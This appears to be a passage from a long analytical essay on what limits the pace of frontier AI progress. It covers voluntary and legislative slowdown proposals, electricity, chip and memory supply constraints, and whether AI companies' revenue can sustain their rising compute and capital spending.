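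Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry's leaders set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public, and a leader has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that preserves everyone's current position. This conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else write the rules, but it does not show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

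On 29 September Amodei and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets up no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models.

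CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. Like the chip firms, they now share dated targets, but these targets are for supervision rather than technology.

Their leaders have meanwhile asked for stricter rules. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. It would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and let regulators block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safety improvements. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may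 exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

### How much the proposals would slow progress

Chip firms kept to the roadmap because a supplier that ignored the dates lost sales. An agreed slowdown gives AI companies the opposite incentive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit them all. Companies will therefore keep to a slowdown only if they can check on one another or if a government enforces it.

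Anthropic acted alone in postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But according to Amodei's account in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If its rivals carry on, the delay will shrink Anthropic's lead and set the frontier back by six weeks at most.

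Checking on competitors is difficult. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. American competition law may be another obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from cooperation that clearly makes AI safer. SEMATECH faced less antitrust risk because its members did joint research, which a 1984 law had made legally safer, and still competed to sell more chips, whereas an agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks much more like a cartel.

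A legal waiting period would avoid that problem, because the government would impose it. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Parekh notes that Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days. Safety work is exempt in both cases.

Waiting w days for a new model delays researchers' work by less than w days, because they can use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make them s times as fast as the old one does, then during the wait they do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model. They therefore finish w(1 − 1/s) days later than they would have without the rule.

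| Speed-up from the new model (s) | Delay from a 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If each ECI point raises research productivity by 4 to 9 per cent, as estimated, a model five points better than its predecessor speeds up research by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about 130 days. A 90-day wait would stretch that to between 145 and 160 days, slowing the trend by about 10 to 20 per cent. Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow it by 2 to 4 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller, because experiments also take computing time.

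The rule would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development sharply. With a 90-day wait, new models could help build their successors only about four times a year, however capable they became. The rule would then mainly keep progress steady by preventing a runaway acceleration, as Amodei intends.

Limits on capability could slow progress much more, since a developer that reached one would have to stop until its safeguards improved. Amodei's essay gives no values for these limits, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and Altman and Brockman give none either. Without values or an agreed test for adequate safeguards, nobody can estimate how long such a stop would last.

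## Electricity, chip and memory supply

Even if nobody agrees to slow down, AI companies can build only as fast as they can get electricity, chips and memory. Electricity seldom limited earlier computing. While Dennard scaling lasted, each generation of chips could do 2.8 times as many operations per second for the same power, so a buyer could plug a much faster computer into the same socket. Even after it ended, American electricity use stayed almost flat from 2005 to 2023 as smartphones and cloud computing spread, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

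AI's computing power has grown much faster than its energy efficiency, and power stations have to make up the difference.

### Why AI's power use doubles every year

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large AI systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Operations per joule, counting the whole facility's energy use, grew only 1.34-fold a year. This implies that power demand grew about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.34), close to the yearly doubling that the researchers found directly. The leading system needed 13 megawatts in 2019, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis needed about 300 in March 2025.

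The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and many of the power figures are estimates based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI's later figures agree with them fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI energy use* puts the doubling time for that site's power at ten months. These rates imply that efficiency improves by about 43 per cent a year.

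Both rates are slower than the 55 per cent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best GPUs, partly because their figure includes one-time gains that Nvidia made before 2019. An AI data centre also powers many other components, and GPUs use only about 40 per cent of its electricity.

The end of Dennard scaling explains only part of the growth in AI's electricity use, and the rest comes from how quickly AI companies have expanded. Had Dennard scaling continued, with a new chip generation every two years, efficiency would have risen about 1.67-fold a year. If the computing performance of AI systems had still grown 2.5-fold a year, their power use would have risen 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling.

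### What a gigawatt becomes in four years

A facility that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites an estimate that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of national demand, so the national total was about 4,000 TWh. The table shows how much power the successor to a one-gigawatt site would need four years later at each of the measured rates.

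| Basis for the growth rate | Power after four years | Electricity per year | Share of American use in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance divided by efficiency (1.87-fold a year) | 12 GW | 106 TWh | 2.7% |
| Doubling every year | 16 GW | 140 TWh | 3.5% |
| Doubling every ten months | 28 GW | 244 TWh | 6.1% |

The United States could generate that much power, but delivering it to one place would be hard. The country's largest power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Pilz and colleagues expected a 2-gigawatt system in 2028 to be feasible but thought that 9 gigawatts at one site by 2030 would face severe permit and equipment problems. Developers could instead spread a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands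 of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

The total power needed by all sites is therefore a more serious limit than the size of any one site. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that doubled every year for four years and the centres ran constantly, they would use about 4,200 TWh a year, more than the United States uses now. Ostrovsky puts the American part of the trend at about 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the 120 gigawatts that all American industry used on average in 2025.

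The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth. Electricity use by data centres of all kinds rose 17 per cent in 2025, while overall electricity use rose 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's total. The agency's November 2026 outlook raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh and attributes about three-quarters of the growth to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

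The IEA's data suggest that this forecast could be too low. The IEA expects AI to account for three-quarters of the growth by 2030, or about 44 gigawatts of constant use. It also tracks 93 sites built for AI, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts and should reach about 50 gigawatts once complete. If the remaining 33 gigawatts ran at 75% of capacity, these sites alone would account for more than half of the growth expected from AI. The forecast could still be right if companies finish these sites late or start few others, and the IEA does assume that equipment shortages will slow construction.

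### Whether power is the binding limit

*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, makes the strongest claim for electricity's importance. It proposes that AI capability now grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, measured in tokens per joule. An AI data centre runs thousands of chips together for weeks, and each chip wastes electricity whenever it waits for memory or the network. On this view, a country gains more from cheap, quick power connections and well-run data centres than from having the smallest transistors. The paper also quotes a warning to investors from ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability".

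Watt's law is hard to dispute as arithmetic, since tokens per second always equal joules per second times tokens per joule. But the same equation would hold if power were plentiful and chips scarce. To show that power is the binding limit, CSIS would need evidence that companies have chips they cannot power. It cites none, although it does list real obstacles, such as transformer shortages and slow grid connections. It concedes that markets can overcome these in time, and worries mainly that the United States will lose ground to China before they do.

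So far, limited power supply has not held the largest projects below their earlier growth trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading system would use 600 megawatts in June 2026 and 1 gigawatt a year later. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites were already approaching 1 gigawatt by November 2026. The largest, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. But these projects belong to companies that can pay for their own power plants, so we can't infer from them how many smaller projects are waiting for power.

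Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably meet the demand, mainly because energy costs little compared with hardware. Pilz and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 allow a rough check. They put a 9-gigawatt system at $200 billion for hardware and $90 billion for buildings, or about $22 billion and $10 billion per gigawatt. If the hardware lasts four years and the buildings fifteen, each gigawatt costs about $6.2 billion a year before electricity. A gigawatt-year of electricity at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American household price, costs $1.4 billion, or 18 per cent of the total. At half that price, which is closer to what large users pay, it is about 10 per cent. Paying twice the usual price for power would therefore raise a company's total costs by only about a tenth.

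Waiting for power is far more expensive. Hardware worth $22 billion that lasts four years loses about $15 million in value each day it sits without power, so companies have a strong reason to pay for whatever source of electricity they can get first.

### Grid queues and on-site power

American companies struggle mainly to get connected to the grid. Before connecting a new power plant or data centre, the grid's operator simulates how it would change power flows at times of peak demand. If any line would overload, someone has to pay for an upgrade and wait for it. The median power plant's wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes only about 2.1 years (25 months) to build.

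That estimate leaves out some of the delay. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun, and stops when the site's capacity first reaches a gigawatt. The figure would therefore exclude years spent looking for a site with available power, as well as projects that never got that far.

Grid operators usually study connection requests in the order they arrive, and filing one costs little, so developers file speculative requests or submit the same project in several places to see where it could connect most cheaply. They have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests submitted since 2000. When a developer withdraws, the operator can have to redo its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed that the developer would pay for certain upgrades. Longer queues give developers more reason to file early and to submit more requests.

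Texas is the clearest example. By October 2025, developers had asked to connect 143.5 gigawatts of data centres to the grid that supplies 90 per cent of the state's electricity. The highest demand that grid had ever met was 85.9 gigawatts, and its operator forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028. In November 2026 the IEA listed northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as other places where planned data centres far exceed what the grid can support, but added that companies will not build all of them. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) warns that duplicate and speculative filings inflate estimates of demand. David Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* treats an announced data centre as a claim on power, land and political permission that may not turn into consumption.

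Many companies now generate their own electricity. When xAI opened Colossus in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. According to Ostrovsky, this let it bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than half of the data centres added in the United States each year will have their own power supply. Such plants usually cost more to run than a grid connection and are less reliable. They can also provoke local opposition. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis after xAI installed its turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

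Operators could also connect data centres sooner by agreeing to use less power at peak times. A grid has to be large enough for the few hours of highest demand, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent, all of it at peak times. That cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Ostrovsky concedes that companies would already be doing this if it were easy, and interrupting a training run that uses 100,000 chips is costly.

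New power plants will help only slowly. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, models what happens if data centres demand more electricity than expected. The extra demand leads to hardly any additional power plants by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants meet 55 to 85 per cent of it by running for more hours. By 2035 there is time to build more plants.

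China's experience suggests that the American delays are largely institutional. After touring the country's AI industry, the technology analyst Rui Ma told Fortune (2025) that people there regard power for data centres as a "solved problem", though she is not an energy expert and was repeating what she had heard in meetings. Even if electricity is plentiful, Chinese companies are short of chips because American export controls keep the best ones out of the country, whereas American companies are short of grid connections. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (*AI data centers*).

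### Why packaging and memory ran short

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the chip industry had a lot of capacity it could redirect to AI. It was making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and a factory can switch to a new chip design fairly easily. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) credits this reserve with much of AI's early growth. The reserve seems to be shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

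Factories could not redirect capacity so easily for two parts of an AI chip, the memory and the packaging. Ordinary graphics cards have memory chips soldered around the processor on a circuit board. An AI processor needs data much faster, so its makers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips connected by thousands of vertical wires. A packaging plant mounts these stacks next to the processor on a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. Before 2023, few products needed either HBM or this kind of packaging, so the industry had built little capacity for them.

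Newer chips need more packaging capacity and more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100 has one large piece of processor silicon and 80 gigabytes of HBM, while the B300 has two pieces and 288 gigabytes. A packaging plant that doubles the area it can process ships no more products if each one takes up twice the area. TSMC, which packages most of Nvidia's AI chips, aimed to roughly double its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and customers still wanted more than it could supply.

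The memory shortage spread to products unrelated to AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and most of the world's ordinary working memory (DRAM). Micron estimates that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. If a manufacturer moves a tenth of its ordinary DRAM wafers to HBM, it makes 10 per cent less ordinary memory, and the HBM it gains has only about a third of the capacity it gave up.

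A small loss of supply can raise prices sharply, because makers of computers and phones can't quickly redesign their products to use less memory. If their price elasticity of demand were 0.2, a 10 per cent fall in supply would raise the price by about 70 per cent. Prices rose steeply in 2026. In January the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in the first quarter, and a month later it raised the forecast to 90 to 95 per cent. Micron had announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply larger customers.

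In November 2026 the IEA still named advanced packaging, memory and power equipment as the main bottlenecks in the supply chain, and it expects them to last for years. CSIS's claim that electricity, rather than silicon, is the limiting factor is therefore too simple. A company may have to wait for either chips or a transformer even when everything else is ready.

### How scarcity affects the cost of AI

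A shortage can raise the cost of hardware even while the technology improves. If memory makes up 20 per cent of the cost of an AI server and its price doubles, the server costs 20 per cent more. If performance per dollar otherwise improves by 49 per cent a year, offsetting that increase takes five and a half months. If a shortage kept doubling memory prices every half-year, the rising cost would more than cancel the improvement.

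Rental prices respond to changes in supply faster than purchase prices do. Many AI developers rent chips by the hour. The rent of an old chip normally falls as better ones arrive. If a new chip does twice as much work and rents for $4 an hour, nobody should pay more than about $2 an hour for the old one. But if the new chips are sold out, customers who need computing immediately may bid more than that, so an old chip's rent can rise even as it becomes obsolete.

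Demand for older chips seems to have held up. Anthropic has taken over the use of the original Colossus, which opened in 2024 with H100-generation chips. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, also describes how attempts to save computing capacity accidentally made Anthropic's coding product worse at least three times. In such cases, the shortage leaves customers with poorer service, which price indices don't measure.

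Higher chip rents need not make AI answers more expensive. If rents rose 40 per cent in a year while better algorithms tripled the output per chip, each token would cost less than half as much as before. For buyers of AI, a chip shortage is more likely to slow the fall in prices than to reverse it. Developers who train frontier models are less protected from higher rents, because they use their algorithmic gains to train better models and still need as many chips as they can get.

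### Delays and lasting ceilings

Most of these shortages should end within a few years, because high prices pay for new capacity. A memory factory takes two to three years to build, and the industry has often gone from shortage to glut. Memory prices rose steeply in 2017, for example, and collapsed in 2019 after manufacturers expanded. High prices are less reliable at speeding up grid connections. A developer can offer more for a turbine but usually cannot pay to move up the grid queue, so relief depends partly on regulators. Export controls could keep Chinese companies short of chips for much longer. Asianet Newsable mentions reports that TSMC and Samsung have suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers because of new American rules.

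However, some sources of growth will run out even if every factory and power line is built on time. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. Developers have closed the gap partly by using a larger share of the available chips for their biggest training runs and partly by training for longer. A share that doubles every year would rise from 5 to 100 per cent in just over four years. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would take 16 months by 2030, long enough for better chips and methods to make the model outdated before it was finished.

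Electricity sets a similar limit. If American AI data centres do reach 100 gigawatts in 2030, two more doublings would take them to 400 gigawatts, close to the country's average electricity use in 2023. So AI's power use cannot keep doubling every year much beyond the early 2030s unless the United States expands its electricity supply many times faster than it has in recent decades or companies build most new centres abroad.

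Reaching that limit would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it. If AI's electricity supply then grew by 10 per cent a year and efficiency kept improving 1.34-fold a year, total computing power would grow 1.47-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. That is slightly faster than Moore's law, a doubling every two years, and it could continue until chips approached their physical efficiency limits.

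## Capital spending and whether revenue can sustain it

Even when power and chips are available, someone has to pay for them. The chip industry kept paying for new factories for decades, even as they became more expensive. Under Rock's law, which Moore attributed to Intel board member Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, or grows about 19% a year. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore’s Law and Rock’s Law* (2025) puts the cost of a single advanced factory at more than $10 billion. One of the machines that print patterns on wafers costs about $200 million, according to IET's *The price of independence*.

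The industry's revenue grew 80-fold over Moore's 35 years, but Rock's law implies that the cost of a factory rose about 430-fold, so revenue could pay for only about a fifth as many factories at the end as at the start. Each new factory made far more transistors than an old one, so the industry needed fewer of them, and companies without enough orders to fill one dropped out. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on buildings and equipment, which it can sustain because the spending grows roughly in step with sales.

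### Why training costs cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend about $150 billion on one four years later. Over the same four years, the cost of a chip factory would only double.

Having fewer companies would not help AI for long. If one company replaced five of equal size, it could spend five times as much as each of them had. That would cover more than nine years of rising costs at the pace of Rock's law, but only about 15 months at 3.5-fold a year.

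Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model's sales bring in twice what it cost to train, after subtracting the cost of running it. Without outside money, the company can at most double its training budget each year. To increase the budget 3.5-fold, it would need to earn $3.50 for every dollar spent on training, before paying for anything else. If a $1 billion model brings in $2 billion and its successor costs $3.5 billion, the company is $1.5 billion short, and the shortfall also grows 3.5-fold a year. Investors can cover it at first, but eventually training costs can grow no faster than revenue.

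Progress would continue if spending slowed. If training budgets stopped growing, training compute would still rise 1.49-fold a year because of improvements in chip performance per dollar. If algorithms also kept making training three times as efficient each year, the combined gain would be about 4.5-fold a year, compared with 15-fold today. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half the present pace. However, algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had less computing power for experiments.

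### What the companies spend and earn

Anthropic's finances are the best documented because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026, when it raised a record $81.3 billion. American rules require a company to have its annual accounts audited before it lists, but not its figures for part of a year. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from press reports and statements by its executives.

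Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue figures, and Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) gives those for the latest months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates Anthropic's latest compute spending. The best collections of figures for OpenAI are Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and, for revenue, You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's capital spending on buildings and equipment.

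| | Amount | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, audited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing, part of a year | Moran |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | Published research estimate | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's revenue, annual rate in August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press reports | You and Bye |
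| OpenAI's compute, 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Forecast in testimony by its president | Epoch AI |
| Four cloud companies' capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion | Company quarterly results | Fitzgerald |
| The same, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts | Fitzgerald |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing, about twice its revenue of $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of its revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that came from loans that investors can exchange for shares. These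 loans rose in value with Anthropic's valuation, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, even though no cash left the company.

Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Subtracting the first half from the nine-month total leaves revenue of about $16.9 billion, 46 per cent more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown about 2.4-fold. Computing costs were nearly 60 per cent of revenue, a slightly higher share than in the first half. Growth of 46 per cent a quarter compounds to about 4.6-fold a year, only a little faster than the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in Anthropic's compute spending. One quarter is not enough to establish a trend, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to have picked up again since.

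### Depreciation and debt

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computers, so the cloud companies bear much of the financial risk. A cloud company pays for a chip up front but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, which is called depreciation. A $30,000 chip with an expected life of five years lowers reported profit by $6,000 a year.

Fast growth in spending therefore makes profits look better than cash flow. If a company's spending on equipment grows 70 per cent a year and it writes off each purchase evenly over five years, its yearly depreciation is only about 45 per cent of that year's spending. If spending then stopped growing, depreciation would more than double over the next four years, and profits would fall unless revenue had grown enough to cover the increase. If the company instead expected its chips to last three years, depreciation during the period of growth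 would be about 64 per cent of spending.

Cash has already become tight. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its business brought in over twelve months, and Meta's investment exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investor site. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Meta also hopes to sell up to $95 billion of new shares.

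Most forecasts still show spending rising in 2027. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to invest up to $1.16 trillion, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Colette Kress of Nvidia has forecast $1.3 trillion for the five largest, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), though Nvidia sells chips to these companies. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it plans to stop relying on outside finance, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

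AI developers have also promised large future payments. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) totals Anthropic's named compute contracts at about $637 billion. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, while the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $441 billion. The totals probably differ because they count different obligations. If Anthropic spread $637 billion evenly over seven years, it would pay $91 billion a year, more than twice what it pays now. If computing took 60 per cent of revenue, revenue would have to average about $150 billion a year, or 2.2 times the third quarter's annualised rate. Revenue could grow much more slowly than it has and still reach that average, but it could not stagnate.

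A company that orders too much computing can fail even if demand keeps growing. Suppose it expects revenue to rise from $50 billion to $200 billion and commits to $120 billion of computing. If revenue only doubles to $100 billion, its computing bill exceeds its revenue. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), Amodei would rather lose customers for a time than bankrupt Anthropic by overestimating demand. Such caution can slow spending even while lenders are still willing to fund it.

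### How long a model has to earn back its cost

A chip factory can earn money long after newer ones open. TSMC still sells chips made with processes it introduced more than a decade ago, because cars and household appliances don't need the newest processes. The leading AI model loses its advantage much sooner, since American developers are rarely more than a few months behind one another.

Emberson and Roodman's price data show how quickly income from a new capability could shrink. When a capability is new, its price falls by 66 per cent a quarter. If the price kept falling at that rate and the quantity sold stayed the same, the first quarter would bring in 66 per cent of all the revenue the capability would ever earn, and the first two quarters 88 per cent. A developer would therefore have to recover almost all of its training costs within six months.

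The actual pressure is weaker than this, because the quantity sold usually rises as prices fall, companies seldom cut the posted prices of old models, and many customers move on to the same company's next model. But a developer keeps those customers only if it keeps releasing strong models, so the short life of each model pushes the developer to spend on the next one.

Chips remain useful after the model trained on them becomes obsolete, because the developer can use them to train a successor or rent them to someone else. Epoch AI reports that xAI has rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. While chips are scarce, a company that falls behind can recover some of what it spent on them, though in a glut it might not find anyone willing to pay that much.

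### Whether revenue can pay for several more generations

Recent revenue growth is the best reason to expect large budgets to continue. You and Bye combine OpenAI and Anthropic so that customers who switch between them do not distort the trend. Their combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. The total is approximate because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

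Capital is also available, at least for now. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and a share sale raised that to roughly $210 billion, not counting what it has earned and spent since. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

How long this growth in spending lasts depends mostly on revenue. A company that spends 60 per cent of its revenue on computing and increases that spending 3.5-fold a year will be spending all its revenue on computing in a little over three years if revenue triples each year, or in 11 months if revenue only doubles each year.

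Reserves would not postpone the problem for long. If Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled each year from its current rate of about $40 billion and its revenue doubled each year from $68 billion, in the first year it would spend $160 billion on computing and earn about $135 billion, a gap its reserves could easily cover. In the second year it would spend $640 billion and earn $270 billion, and the reserves would run out. It could sell more shares, but investors are most likely to refuse when growth slows. They can also change their minds quickly. In late October some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). By its debut the valuation was back near $2 trillion.

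Whether revenue can sustain the spending depends mainly on whether each more expensive generation of models is worth more than its extra cost. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* proposes a test. If a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much, a model that can do tasks twice as long justifies at most twice the cost. The length of task that models can complete, known as their time horizon, grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. That is slightly slower than training costs grew, so progress on that trend would narrowly fail the test. At the recent pace of about sevenfold a year, it would pass easily. The participant considers the test too simple, since a model that can finish a whole project may be worth much more than one that can do half of it.

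You and Bye also describe how the growth might be a single spurt. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then threefold in 2024. Coding agents became much more useful in late 2025 and may be causing a similar surge. If so, revenue growth should slow once most programmers who want agents have them, unless better models open up other kinds of work. There may be early signs of a slowdown. The two companies nearly doubled their joint revenue in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double it again, but the dates and amounts are too uncertain to be sure.

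### Why compute growth may slow from about 2027

Frontier developers have so far increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If their combined computing power grows fourfold a year from a 20 per cent share while the world's total triples, their share will reach 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five.

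After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the industry adds chips. Chips deliver 49 per cent more computing per dollar each year, so the industry would have to increase its investment about 2.7-fold a year to sustain fourfold annual growth. Investment would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output, so $7 trillion would be about 7 per cent. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

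A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. If that refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, the rate would fall from fivefold a year to about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold. Better chips alone would provide the lower rate if training budgets stayed constant, so the forecast comes close to assuming that spending stops growing. The companies' plans for 2027 suggest that spending will not stop growing so soon.

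Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in AI progress, but he does not base this on a fall in spending or revenue. He still sees room for about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, and suspects that higher spending on inference could keep time horizons rising for a while, though each gain would cost more. On his view, progress could slow even if investors kept paying for more computing.

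### How much slower spending would slow AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect of slower compute growth on METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. First, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power:

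growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

The constant λ measures how much additional computing speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If developers spend a steady share of their computing on experiments, slower compute growth limits both training and algorithmic progress. Because horizons and computing both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the two rates are proportional. On a logarithmic scale, halving compute growth would therefore halve horizon growth.

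They tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models differ in size but use much the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose in a roughly straight line as training compute increased about 10,000-fold, with some flattening at the top. A single slope for all the models and tests explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation, or 95 per cent after they adjusted for how well the developers had balanced model size and data.

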